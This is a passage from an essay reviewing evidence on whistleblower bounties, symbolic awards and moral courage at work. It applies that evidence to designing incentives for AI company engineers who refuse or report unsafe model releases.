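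Perhaps the most interesting result for an AI company is that the instruction alone, with no money attached, raised the share of players willing to inform from 33% to 55%, and from 12% to 47% among players who had gained. Each of these groups had only about 17 players, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a rule that every employee must report a missing safety test would take almost no effort to write. *The effect of incentive framing and descriptive norms* (Zhou, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment on reporting inside firms, in which penalties had a greater advantage over rewards when people thought reporting was already common.

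In a second experiment, with 364 participants and no incentives, Schmolke and Utikal varied how the misconduct affected the person receiving the report. Among players who had lost points, 76% informed a recipient who had also lost, but only 44% informed one who was unaffected and 41% one who had gained. They had reason to be wary of recipients who had gained, who took an average of 8 points from the culprit, while other recipients took an average of 62 or more. The pattern was weak among players who had not lost points. Even so, it is discouraging for someone who must report a missing test to an executive whose stock will rise with the launch. A more neutral recipient might encourage her as much as a modest prize would.

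### Who responds to a reward, and when it backfires

Rewards seem to work best on people with little moral motive to report. Schmolke and Utikal describe a survey by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel in which participants imagined discovering fraud at work. Those with strong moral motives gave similar answers whatever the law offered, while those with weak motives were most willing to report when the law promised a high reward or threatened a fine. They also describe an experiment by Bryan Stikeleather in which employees with higher wages reported more, and employers gained less from adding a reward when employees' own motives were stronger. Cash rewards may therefore do little to increase reporting by highly paid AI engineers who chose their jobs partly out of concern about safety.

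In certain contexts, offering people a financial reward can also make them less likely to report wrongdoing than offering nothing, as Berger and colleagues found in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*. In *Rewards and Fear of Being Labeled As Racist*, Dhaliwal, Farrar and Hausserman let potential whistleblowers on tax fraud choose the size of their reward, but this did not significantly raise their willingness to report someone of a different race. An engineer who fears that her colleagues will call her an alarmist has a similar problem, because a payment does not answer the accusation.

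Such failures are the exception. Beri and Baker, who collected the real cases described earlier, cite the economist Niklas Wallmeier's 2023 review of the experiments. They read it as showing that rewards make people more likely to report, and that the evidence on crowding out is conflicting. The studies above suggest that the results conflict partly because experimenters have offered money for different acts. Taking a reward is easier to justify when it is for punishing a cheating boss to benefit the public than when it is for endangering a fellow teacher's job.

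One way to avoid the moral objection is to give the money to a good cause instead of the employee. Kelly, Lennard and Tian, in *Accounting Perspectives*, compared these "prosocial" rewards with cash for the employee. The prosocial rewards raised the likelihood of internal reporting compared with no reward, and were no less motivating than cash. There was weak evidence that they worked by making reporting seem more moral, an effect that cash did not have.

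This experiment is especially relevant to AI because the employees were unsure whether misconduct had taken place and how much harm it might do, much like the engineer with the untested model. A prize that sent $100,000 to a charity of her choice would not improve her finances, but it might spare her the suspicion that she had objected for money. Bénabou and Tirole warn that onlookers may see vanity in giving a prize away, but this would apply less if the rules had fixed the donation in advance.

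Cash may have an advantage in deterring wrongdoers. In *Using Prosocial Rewards and Cash Rewards in Whistleblower Programs*, both kinds of reward made people expect more reporting when they thought about a potential whistleblower, but only cash did so when they imagined committing the misconduct themselves. Neither changed how likely they thought they were to commit it.

These findings deserve some caution because of the methods used to obtain them. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, sort these methods into four groups: imagined scenarios, memories of real events, staged situations that participants experience directly, and economic games. Much of the evidence on rewards comes from scenarios, in which nobody risks anything, and from games, in which people risk a few dollars. Schmolke and Utikal point out that people's stated intentions have been a poor guide to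 whether they actually blow the whistle. Participants in Feldman and Lobel's survey also predicted that they would report more readily than other people would, which cannot be true of all of them.

### What moved real whistleblowers

Real cases involve larger risks, but it is harder to tell what caused what. Beri and Baker found moral motives far more often than financial ones in their 30 cases. They also looked for signs that the whistleblower expected to gain status, such as fame or a reputation as an upstanding citizen. They found such signs in one case, ruled the motive out in 19, and could not tell in the other 10. Even if hope of status played a part in all 10 unclear cases, the total would be only 11 of 30, or 37%.

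The fear of losing status was much more common, weighing on the whistleblower in at least 47% of the cases and possibly as many as 77%. Between 40% and 83% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Between 43% and 83% feared retaliation, and most of the 30 went on to suffer it. If AI staff are similar, an honour may do more by reducing the disgrace they expect than by offering them fame.

The single case does not show that honours fail to motivate people, because few of these whistleblowers could have had a particular award in mind. The cases also cannot show what the prospect of money would have done, since only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them. People also have good reason to hide a wish for status. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering colleagues who had known about the wrongdoing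 and kept quiet.

The larger problem is that the lists Beri and Baker used, from Wikipedia and an American support group, the Government Accountability Project, leave out everyone who kept quiet. Suppose 1,000 employees discover something dangerous at work. 900 say nothing, 90 speak up without effect, and 10 succeed and become well known. Studying the 10 can show that most of them acted on conscience. But if most of the silent 900 were equally troubled, conscience doesn't explain why some people spoke. The 900 also include anyone who would have spoken up for an award, had there been one.

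Sampling famous whistleblowers distorts the other figures too. Only 13% of them sought anonymity, probably because anonymous people seldom become famous. The rate of retaliation could be too high, because a sacked whistleblower makes a better news story, or too low, because people whose employers crushed them early on may never have reached the news.

Beri and Baker found some support in a study less biased towards famous whistleblowers. In 2010 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published interviews with 26 people who had sued pharmaceutical companies under a law that entitled them to between 15% and 25% of whatever the government recovered. Even with that much money at stake, the three leading motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. However, the motives were self-reported, and this study too included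 only people who had come forward.

### American bounties

Those 26 people used the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after suppliers had defrauded the Union Army. It allows a private person to sue a company on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, now usually between 15% and 30%. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a person who reports financial misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties if they exceed $1 million. Similar programmes cover tax evasion and commodities trading. Regulators elsewhere have been warier, and two in Britain told Parliament in 2014 that they strongly opposed such payments.

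The best-known evidence for bounties comes from a 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. According to Butler and colleagues, employees exposed the fraud in 41% of cases in industries where the False Claims Act offered them a reward, compared with 14% where it didn't. Rewards may not explain all of this large gap, because industries that sell to the government differ from others in many ways. For example, their frauds may be easier for staff to recognise, or more lawyers may specialise in bringing such cases.

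Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, came closer to showing cause and effect. They used more than 5,000 lawsuits filed under the Act between 1994 and 2012 to study three appeals court rulings that made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the United States but not in others. Where the potential reward went up, the number of lawsuits rose by 6.9%. The Department of Justice also investigated the cases for longer, and a slightly larger share ended in a settlement, so the additional lawsuits do not seem to have been frivolous. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to have raised the matter inside the company first. This last result is reassuring given Iwasaki's prediction that large external rewards eventually drive out internal reports, although Dey and colleagues could not see complaints that never reached a court.

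The 6.9% increase is modest, but it measures the effect of making an existing bounty more generous, which is weak evidence of what introducing one where none existed would do. Similarly, a first AI award might change behaviour even if a second would add little.

The lawsuits also contain some of the best evidence on what happens to employees who speak up. The employees reported that most companies ignored their concern and only 6% opened an internal investigation. More than a third of the employees lost their jobs, and only 21% suffered no retaliation. Their income afterwards was about 8.6% lower than that of comparable colleagues, or roughly $6,500 a year. But they could expect an average reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of the loss. Dyck and colleagues had earlier found worse outcomes among just 17 employees, of whom 82% were fired, left under pressure or ended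 up with significantly different duties.

For most workers, a bounty of this size can make up for the lost income, but it would do much less for AI staff. Dey and colleagues estimated income from typical earnings in each person's neighbourhood, so their estimates would miss the loss of a large block of stock. A reward of $140,000 would cover 7% of a $2 million stake.

The odds of getting a bounty are poor. The SEC received 3,923 tips in 2015 and about 24,980 in its 2024 financial year, when it made awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. This ratio is only a rough guide, because cases take years and many tips are worthless. But if an average tip had those odds, even the chance of a $5 million award would be worth less than $10,000 on average. An insider with documents has a much better chance. The few very large awards make news, which may lead people to overestimate their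 prospects, and an AI prize could benefit from the same mistake.

A bounty for AI staff would have a precedent outside finance. In 2015 Congress created a bounty, modelled on the SEC's, for people who report safety violations by car companies. Both pay only if a company has broken a rule.

### From reporting a crime to refusing a release

This evidence applies most closely to the engineer's case while she is dealing with the missing test. Someone has broken a company rule, and she can prove it from the logs. Reporting that to an executive is ordinary internal whistleblowing, so the findings about instructions, neutral recipients and whether anyone acts on a report should apply reasonably well.

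Now suppose the team had run the test properly and the model had passed, but she thought the test too weak to detect the danger. The release would be lawful and within company policy, so there would be no culprit and no fine to fund a bounty. In the games of Butler and colleagues and of Schmolke and Utikal, much of the satisfaction of reporting may have come from seeing a cheat punished, and she would not get that from refusing. But she would avoid the discomfort that Fiorin found among teachers, because she would be declining to do her own work instead of informing on someone else's. Payment might therefore be less likely to backfire for a refusal than for a report, though nobody has tested this.

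Her uncertainty would also matter more. Participants in those two games knew exactly how large a loss the misconduct would cause and who would bear it. She would be weighing a small chance of a very large harm, and colleagues who know as much as she does would disagree with her. Public judgement could easily deter her. If people hesitate to report a definite loss that the public has not noticed, they may hesitate more over a loss that might never occur. Of the experiments described here, only the one by Kelly and colleagues left participants unsure whether anything was wrong, and it concerned possible misconduct, not a legitimate decision that might prove disastrous.

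The time available also differs. In 80% of Beri and Baker's cases the wrongdoing was continuing, typically for about three years, and at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering it. They had time to consult lawyers and find out about rewards. An engineer who learns of a problem on Thursday, with the launch due on Monday, has only a few days to do the same.

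A modified version of Butler and colleagues' game could test some of this at little cost. The manager would choose whether to take a legal gamble that enriched the firm but had, say, a one-in-twenty chance of wiping out the public's earnings. An employee could pay to stop it before anyone knew the outcome. The experimenters would promise some employees cash, some a donation to charity and some a public honour from a jury. The jury would honour a sound decision even if the gamble would have succeeded.

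## Awards and inducement prizes for work that can be measured

No experimenter has yet honoured people for stopping a risky gamble, but several have given people cards and certificates for ordinary work and measured what they did next. The best of these trials include some random selection, because awards normally go to people who already work hard. If those winners later outperform everyone else, the award may not be the reason.

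### Awards that increased effort

Wikipedia loses many of its volunteer editors soon after they join. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested whether an honour would keep them. With the help of experienced editors, Gallus created the "Edelweiss with Star" award for newcomers to the German-language version. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened out vandals and advertisers and drew about 150 winners by lot from the roughly 370 newcomers who remained. Each winner received a picture of the award on their user page and a place on a public list of winners. They did not know they had been chosen by lot. The award carried no money and could hardly help anyone's career, because most editors use pseudonyms.

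In the following month, 42% of the 1,617 winners edited again, compared with 35% of the 2,390 newcomers who did not win. The gap had shrunk to about three percentage points by the second quarter, stayed there for the rest of the year, and was too small to distinguish from chance after that. Some winners received further awards in the first six months, so the later gaps do not measure the effect of the first award alone.

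Winners also did more of the dull work of coordinating with other editors. In the first month, 19% wrote on discussion pages, compared with 13% of non-winners, which may mean they had begun to feel part of the community. Only 5.8% copied the award to a more prominent place on their profile, so few seem to have wanted to show it off.

Gallus advises caution about a first result of this kind. A positive result from a trial like this would have a 17% chance of being right if one in a hundred such ideas were true, and a 69% chance if one in ten were.

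The Wikipedia award encouraged people to continue something they had already chosen to do. An AI company might similarly use an honour to encourage an employee who has raised one small concern to raise another. That is a more modest aim than persuading an employee who has never raised a concern to refuse to sign off a release.

An award can also increase effort before anyone has won it. For *Getting More Work for Nothing*, Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011) hired students to work on a database for an international charity and told some of them that the best performance would earn a congratulatory card. The card had no cash value, but the students who could win it produced about 12% more on average than the others.

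Bradler, Dur and colleagues (2014), in *Employee Recognition and Performance*, used a similar card but kept it a surprise. They hired students in Mannheim and Heidelberg for three hours of data entry at a flat 25 euros, paid in advance, and analysed the work of 340 of them. Up to eight students shared a room, and none knew that they were in an experiment. After two hours, an assistant gave out thank-you cards signed by the head of the research institute. Depending on the room, the cards went to everyone, the best three, the best one, or nobody. When only some students received cards, she said the head had not had time to sign more. The table compares output in the last hour with that of rooms that received no cards.

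| Who received a card | All workers | Recipients | Non-recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +5.2% | +5.2% | none |
| The best three | +7.3% | +3.3% (could be chance) | +10% |
| The best one | +5.6% | about zero | +6.6% |

Most of the improvement came from people who did not get a card. Bradler and colleagues suggest that these workers wanted to keep up with the group. If three people in a room of eight get cards, the others learn that they are probably slower than average. They learn much less if only one person gets a card. Recipients might have slowed down for the same reason, but gratitude may have prevented it. The differences between the three ways of distributing cards are too small to rule out chance, so the evidence that scarce awards work better than common ones is weak.

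The result for non-recipients is encouraging because an AI award would have very few winners. But the students could catch up immediately by typing faster, whereas an engineer who reads about a prizewinner can't refuse an unsafe release until someone asks her to help with one.

### Awards that reduced effort

*The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards* (Robinson, Gallus and colleagues, 2019) reports that students' absences went up after some of them were sent certificates for good attendance. The trial covered 15,329 students aged roughly 11 to 18 in 14 Californian school districts, who had each gone at least one month without an absence that autumn. In late January, a third of them received a surprise certificate for their month without an absence. Another third received a letter promising a certificate if they attended every day in February, and the rest received nothing.

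In February, students with the surprise certificate were absent 8.3% more than those who had received nothing. The difference was small in absolute terms, about one extra day of absence for every 17 students, and was no longer statistically clear in March. The promised certificate made no difference on average in February, though it may have motivated the youngest students. In March, when the certificate could no longer be won, students who had been promised it were absent 8.9% more than those who had received nothing.

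To find out why, Robinson and colleagues asked 311 adults online to imagine being a student who received one of the letters, or none. Of those who imagined the surprise certificate, 93% thought they had missed fewer days than their classmates, compared with 65% of those who imagined the promise and 38% of those who imagined no letter. Those who imagined the certificate also thought the school had expected less of them. The certificate seems to have led students to conclude they had done more than enough and could take a day off. In the schools, the effect was strongest among students with poor grades, who probably found the praise more surprising. However, Robinson and colleagues had grades or test scores for only 42% of the students.

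In a survey of 307 educators, only 2% of teachers and 2% of district leaders correctly predicted that a surprise award would reduce student attendance. Robinson and colleagues had expected both awards to improve it. People who design an AI award should therefore be wary of trusting their own sense of how engineers will react.

The wish to be like everyone else could explain the results in both the schools and the data-entry rooms. Workers who got no card learned that they were behind and sped up, while students who got a certificate learned that they were ahead and eased off. An award for refusing an unsafe release could have either effect, depending on what it leads engineers to see as normal conduct. If the citation praises extraordinary heroism, an engineer who finds a missing test may conclude that nobody expects her to object. She may instead feel that silence would fall short of the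 norm if the citation praises the winner for doing what every tester ought to do. On this evidence, the second kind of citation is probably safer.

*Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2016) describes a different problem with an attendance award at an industrial laundry company in the American Midwest. One of the company's five plants began to honour, at a monthly meeting, every employee who had come on time each day and had no unexcused absences. One of these employees, drawn at random, also won a $75 gift card. Gubler and colleagues compared the change in that plant with the change in the other four over the same period, to remove the effect of anything that happened to all five, such as a seasonal rise in demand. But the plant was not chosen at random, so something else specific to it could have contributed to the result.

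Nightingale (2016) reports in *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity* that a monthly attendance award reduced a laundry plant's daily productivity by 1.4%. Employees who had often been late became more punctual. But some also learned to protect their record by taking a sick day when they would otherwise have been late, and they slipped back into bad habits in any month when they had already lost their chance of the award. The award did more harm among employees who had always been on time. They became less punctual once they could no longer win that month, and those with above-average attendance before the scheme became 8% less efficient at washing and sorting laundry, which the award did not cover.

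Gubler and colleagues think the reliable workers felt cheated. They had come on time for years without thanks, and now managers were applauding colleagues who had only just started to. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers neglect an unrewarded task because they are busy with a rewarded one, but the reliable workers in the laundry did worse at both tasks.

AI companies also have people who do good work without thanks. A tester who fixes a faulty evaluation prevents the kind of crisis that a colleague might bravely expose later. If the company honours only people who expose crises, the tester could reasonably feel as the punctual laundry workers did. Gaming the award would be less of a danger here, because an engineer can't easily arrange for her company to plan an unsafe release.

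Awards do not always spoil work outside their scope. In *Awards at work*, Cueni, Frey and Neckermann (2010) studied a large international bank's call centre, where award winners later performed better than comparable colleagues who had not won. Neckermann, Cueni and Frey (2012) add that winners improved in a part of the job that did not count towards the award, with the largest gain after a first award. These data do not come from a randomised trial either. The results may differ from the laundry's because the call-centre findings concern winners, while the laundry's worst losses were among people who felt slighted.

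### Honouring help that managers cannot count

Typing, attendance and edits are easy to record. Refusing a release is more like helping a colleague, which is voluntary, varies from case to case and is seldom recorded. In *Making Help Visible*, Castro, Ho and Mickeler (2026) tested an award for such help among about 1,000 loan officers at Uganda's second-largest bank. Around 60% of an officer's pay depended on how many loans they made, and none of it on helping others.

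Officers named the colleagues who often helped them and the one who helped most. Supervisors also gave ratings, which counted for a third of the score. In a randomly chosen half of the 78 branches, the top-scoring 20% then received a framed certificate signed by the bank's chief executive. Branch managers presented the certificates at a meeting of all staff and explained what each winner had done. Staff were not expecting the first round of awards.

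Two months later, the bank invited every officer to spend about ten minutes writing advice for struggling colleagues. In branches without the award, 42.8% agreed, and the rate was 8.9 percentage points higher in branches with it. Independent experts, who did not know which branches had the award, judged the advice from award branches to be at least as good as advice from the other branches. After six months and a second round of certificates, officers in award branches were also more willing to meet a consultant for an hour (by 11.8 points) and to mentor new staff (by 6.6 points). Officers who had not won the award responded about as strongly as those who had.

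Castro and colleagues also varied who would know that an officer had agreed to write advice. They told some officers that nobody would know, others that colleagues in the branch might see their names, and others that head office might.

| Who might know | Branches without the award | Branches with the award |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 43% | 44% |
| Colleagues | 44% | 51% |
| Head office | 43% | 56% |

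The award made no difference when help was private, so it does not seem to have made anyone more generous. Visibility without the award made no difference either, as the middle column shows. Helping increased only when the award and visibility were combined, and it increased most when senior managers might be watching. Officers apparently took the certificates as evidence that the bank's leaders valued help, and in a survey they agreed strongly that winning one would be good for their careers.

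This could be the most important result for an AI company. The engineer's managers will usually see her refusal, and that is often what frightens her. An honour from the chief executive might persuade her that refusing would not ruin her prospects, but one from an outside foundation could not, because the foundation has no say over her next promotion. If AI staff are like the loan officers who knew that nobody would see what they did, neither kind of honour is likely to produce more anonymous reports.

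The bank's award had a side effect that would be unwelcome in a safety team. After six months, officers in award branches found it a third of a standard deviation harder to turn down a colleague's request, even when they had more urgent work. The difference was almost twice as large among winners. If the engineer refuses her team's request to approve the paperwork before Monday, she is also declining to help her colleagues. A company that gives awards for supporting colleagues could therefore unintentionally make refusals slightly harder.

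Colleagues were better than supervisors at judging who was helpful. In branches without the award, officers whom many peers had named as helpful were more likely to volunteer to write advice, while supervisors' ratings did not predict who would volunteer. A refuser's colleagues may likewise know best whether she had good reasons and checked her facts. But they may also be the people whose launch she delayed, and refusing often makes a person unpopular with the colleagues who vote. The bank did not have this problem because helping colleagues makes a person popular with them.

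The bank's award improved results as well as intentions. New loan officers made more loans for almost a year afterwards, in some months nearly twice as many, presumably because they got more help. There were only about 40 of them, so the bank's total lending rose by around 1%. The winners' own lending did not suffer. Officers also reported little jealousy over the award, with an average score of 25 out of 100, perhaps because one in five of them received it.

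Castro and colleagues repeated the trial at a second lender, with 30 branches and 204 officers, and willingness to help rose by 5.7 percentage points. The winners there may have reacted differently. They describe the result for winners as slightly negative, but their estimates imply that winners were about 36 points less willing to help than similar officers in branches without the award. Each branch had only one winner, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the winners resemble the students who took a day off after receiving a certificate.

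### Medals against money

Few studies have compared an honour directly with cash. In *No margin, no mission*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2012) did so among people recruited by a public health organisation to sell condoms in Zambia. They randomly assigned the sellers to a plain volunteer contract, a small commission, a large commission, or stars on a public display. The stars led to more sales than either commission. However, condoms were cheap and most sellers sold few, so even the large commission came to little money. The trial shows that recognition can beat a small payment, which is encouraging for a foundation that cannot match an AI company's stock grants, but it did not test whether recognition could outweigh the loss of those grants.

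Recognition may also work less well on people who already find their work meaningful. Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) varied how meaningful a job seemed and whether workers received money or recognition. Money increased effort regardless of meaning, while recognition added less when the work already seemed meaningful. Kosfeld and colleagues suggest that meaning and recognition may satisfy the same need. Many safety staff at AI companies chose the job because they think it matters, so they may respond less to an award than students entering data do. The results of the data-entry trial were similar in that the best workers hardly responded to a surprise card alone. In a related experiment that Bradler and colleagues mention, the best workers increased their output when the card came with money.

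The longest record comes from English farming. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studied the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. The society's cash prizes and medals attracted many more entries and were followed by better patents in the same fields, and the medals mattered more than the cash.

Such a comparison can easily mislead, because sponsors tend to offer prizes for whatever already excites inventors. If the society had announced a prize for steam engines during a boom in steam engines, patents would have risen anyway. But for part of the period, the society rotated its prizes among types of machinery on a strict timetable, regardless of what was fashionable. The effect on patents was especially clear under this rotation. Brunt and colleagues also found that inventors moving from other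 subjects could not explain the increase.

A medal for the best plough was also an advertisement. The maker could show it to farmers across the country, and the extra sales may well have been worth more than the cash prize. Medals therefore beat money partly because winners could turn reputation into money. Whether an engineer who refuses a release could do the same depends on who is hiring. A safety institute or a university might value the honour, but De Mot and Mungan's model suggests that the companies with the most to hide would count it against her.

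### Crystal Palace, longitude and the case against prizes

Medals can also influence people who never compete for them. At London's Great Exhibition of 1851, juries awarded medals but no cash to the best of thousands of exhibits. In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, Moser and Nicholas (2013) found that American patenting then rose by 40% in the technologies that had won prizes, compared with other technologies on show. They attribute the increase to the medals drawing inventors' attention to promising fields.

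The judges may have given medals to technologies that were about to take off, in which case patents in those fields would have risen without the medals. Moser and Nicholas adjusted for how fast patenting in each field had been growing before 1851, and the increase remained. This is a weaker safeguard against this bias than a fixed rotation, because a jury might spot a promising invention before it shows up in the patent figures.

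The medals honoured inventions that already existed, so they resemble a recognition award more than an inducement prize. If honouring one refusal drew attention to a neglected danger, such as testing an early version of a model and releasing a later one, staff at other companies might start checking for it, even if they did not want a prize themselves. But the citation would have to describe the danger in some detail, and the company may regard those details as confidential.

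The best-known inducement prize shows that even a measurable goal can be hard to judge. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. The full sum required accuracy to within half a degree, or 30 nautical miles at the equator. The clockmaker John Harrison built a sea watch that kept time well enough to meet this standard on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62. The Board of Longitude, which ran the prize, suspected the result was luck and ordered another trial. The watch succeeded again on the way to Barbados in 1764, but the Board would pay only half until others could make copies. Parliament paid Harrison most of the remainder in 1773, when he was 80.

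The Board had funded Harrison's work for decades, and it had some reason to ask whether anybody else could build such an expensive watch. But it also included supporters of a rival method, which used the position of the moon, and people often tell this as a story of an outsider cheated by astronomers who preferred that method. The case is poor evidence that prizes work, because it can't be compared with what would have happened without one, and a reliable sea clock would have been valuable anyway.

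Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, argues that many of prize advocates' favourite examples are misleading. They often cite the French government's purchase of Louis Daguerre's patent on photography, which it gave to the world. According to Khan, Daguerre had no French patent to sell and had lobbied for a state pension. Khan also finds that prize committees were often arbitrary, and that in Britain social standing and connections helped people win. London's Society of Arts long refused to consider patented inventions, so inventors with something valuable to sell had good reason to stay away.

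Khan's criticism conflicts less directly than it may seem with the research on farm machinery and the Crystal Palace. Khan mainly asks who won and whether they deserved to, and compares prizes with patents as a way of rewarding inventors. Brunt and colleagues and Moser and Nicholas study what happened to invention in fields that had prizes. A prize could attract many inventors to a subject even if it went to the judge's friend. It might do so at least for a while, because entrants would not know beforehand how the judges would decide.

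An award for refusing unsafe AI deployments would be more open to favouritism than a competition for ploughs. The Royal Agricultural Society's judges could set two machines to work and see which did better. A jury choosing between two engineers who refused to approve releases would have to rely on testimony, and many of the people qualified to assess that testimony would know one of the engineers or work for a rival company.

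### When there is nothing to count

Almost everyone in these studies could win without giving up much. The loan officers offered ten minutes or an hour, the students typed faster for an hour, and an inventor whose plough lost could still sell it. We can therefore infer very little from a 12% increase in data entry about how many more engineers would risk $2 million of stock. Also, unlike extra typing, which is nearly always welcome, extra refusals help only if the releases are unsafe.

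Judges in most of these studies could also see what they were rewarding. Seeing the work matters less for an honour than for a cash incentive because, as Gallus points out, the giver of an award does not have to define or measure performance exactly. The Ugandan bank never observed the help it honoured, so it asked the people who had received it. The closest equivalent for a refusal would be to ask colleagues whether the objection was well founded.

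The evidence that awards change how non-winners behave seems the most likely to apply to refusals. It comes from two very different settings, typing rooms and bank branches. The suggested explanation is that people look to awards for signs of what others expect of them, which they could do even when the work cannot be measured. Loan officers received this sign from their own chief executive, in front of colleagues, and could copy the rewarded behaviour within weeks. An annual prize for one heroic refusal at another company would have none of these features. A company could come closer by regularly thanking staff in public for small objections, including those that turned out to be false alarms.

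## Who refuses and who speaks up: research on moral courage at work

Thanking engineers for small objections will achieve little if thanks cannot change their reasons for keeping quiet. Psychologists who study moral courage have looked for those reasons using questionnaires, diaries, interviews and staged situations. Most of this research identifies feelings and circumstances that correlate with speaking up but doesn't show that they cause it, and much of it measures what people say they would do rather than what they actually do.

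### Defining and measuring moral courage

Researchers broadly agree that moral courage involves personal risk, but they differ over motives. *Personality processes of everyday moral courage* (Baumert, Mentrup and colleagues, 2023) uses a working definition of moral courage as intervening against another person's violation of a moral norm, at personal risk and without personal gain. *Moral courage in the workplace* (Sekerka and Bagozzi, 2007) also requires that the person act this way consistently and only from virtuous motives. An engineer who refused partly in the hope of an award would not meet that definition. Her motives hardly matter for safety, since stopping a dangerous release does the same good regardless.

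Baumert and colleagues' definition covers people who were not involved at the start, but the engineer is raising objections about her own work. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) study "moral objection", which fits her better because it includes refusing to take part in a questionable practice as well as speaking up against it.

Sekerka and Bagozzi describe several steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. An engineer who sees a problem in the logs reacts emotionally. She imagines how proud she would be if she spoke up and how disappointed if she didn't, considers what colleagues expect, and asks herself whether she could go through with it. This leads to a desire to act. She then asks whether acting on that desire suits the kind of person she wants to be, and only then decides. Sekerka and Bagozzi list expected rewards among the social forces that influence the initial desire.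 An award might also affect the later step, if it gave her a clearer picture of the engineer she wants to be. But their account is a set of propositions for others to test, and an engineer facing an imminent launch may not go through the steps so neatly.

To measure moral courage, researchers usually ask people to rate themselves. Sekerka, Bagozzi and Charnigo (2009), in *Facing Ethical Challenges in the Workplace*, developed a scale of "professional moral courage" with 199 officers of the US Navy's supply corps. The officers rated how true various statements were of them at work, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The statements covered five qualities:

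- readiness to take on a moral problem
- drawing on several sets of values
- enduring threats
- going beyond what the rules require
- having moral goals

Officers who scored high on one quality usually scored high on the others, so the scale may measure something close to a single trait.

One of the statements was "When I act morally, I like being praised and recognized for it". Sekerka and colleagues counted agreement as a sign of less courage, but they left this and the other reverse-scored statements out of their analysis because some officers seem to have misread them. The study therefore provides no evidence that people who enjoy recognition are less brave.

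Tanner and Witt (2023), in *The Many Facets of Workplace Moral Courage*, argue that courage at work takes more varied forms than earlier scales covered. Using two samples with a total of 995 German employees, they identified five forms: challenging a colleague's misconduct, challenging a supervisor's, opposing unethical orders, confessing mistakes and starting positive changes. Opposing unethical orders comes closest to refusing to sign off a release. Someone might be good at confessing mistakes but poor at resisting a manager, so an award for general "integrity" could easily miss this kind of refusal. Employees' scores predicted how far they kept silent at work, even after Tanner and Witt accounted for the organisation's influence. But they measured courage and silence at about the same time, so the result cannot show that courage came first.

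*Correlations between moral courage scores and social desirability scores*, a study of medical residents and fellows in Argentina, found little sign that the doctors exaggerated their courage to look good. Those who tended to give flattering answers about themselves did not score much higher on two moral courage scales. But experiments suggest that most people are honestly mistaken about how brave they would be.

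### Asking students to do something wrong

Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange studied how 149 students in the Netherlands responded to an unethical request. A researcher asked each student to write a message persuading others to join an experiment on sensory deprivation, in which people spend a long time cut off from sights and sounds. He made it clear that the experiment was risky and that he intended to hide the risks. Students could comply, refuse, or report him by ticking a box on an ethics committee form and putting the form in a mailbox.

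Of the participants, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported him. When the psychologists described the situation to 138 other people and asked what they would do, only 4% thought they would obey.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, extended the experiment with 600 students at the University of Palermo. The researcher told each student that earlier participants had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations after 24 hours of isolation, and that he had stopped some of them from leaving. He wanted to try 72 hours next. He said he was a little worried, but that his career mattered more to him than a person's safety. He then told the student to write an enthusiastic message that used a word such as "exciting" or "superb" and didn't mention the harmful effects. He left the room for two minutes to let the student think.

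Bocchiaro and Zimbardo randomly assigned 100 students to each of six versions.

| Version | Students who refused |
|---|---|
| Alone with the researcher | 21% |
| Told that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| Had just refused another unethical request | 42% |
| Would also have to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Sitting with two students who refused | 76% |
| Only read about the situation and predicted their own response | 86% |

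The students who only read about it may have guessed from the question that something was wrong, which would exaggerate the gap between 86% and 21%. Even so, the gap is very large and similar to the Dutch one. Surveys that ask engineers whether a prize would make them more likely to refuse may therefore be unreliable for planning an award. Baumert and colleagues give a similar warning about hypothetical scenarios, and add that the traits that lead people to intend to act bravely may not be the ones that lead them to act.

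The students had very little to lose. The researcher had already paid them €4, and they had signed a form saying they could keep it if they withdrew. Yet 79% of those who were alone with him did as he asked, and none of them put a warning in the message. Some may have wanted to help someone who seemed friendly, or may not have thought hard about the request. But awkwardness alone seems to be a strong deterrent to refusing, and it would remain even if a fund replaced all of an engineer's lost stock.

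Obedience was lower in Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's *Defying unjust authority* (2010), where only 30% of participants kept following orders to make increasingly hostile comments to another participant. The rest refused at some point, possibly because they were dealing directly with their victim, whereas the Palermo students were putting strangers at risk at a later date. An unsafe AI release is more like the Palermo case in this respect.

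Similar things happen outside the laboratory. *Associations between medical students' stress, academic burnout and moral courage efficacy* cites a study in which roughly half of medical students admitted to violating a patient's dignity, taking part in a safety breach, or examining a patient without valid consent because a clinical teacher asked them to. The students depended on their teachers for training, much as an engineer depends on her manager for promotion.

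### How much depends on temperament

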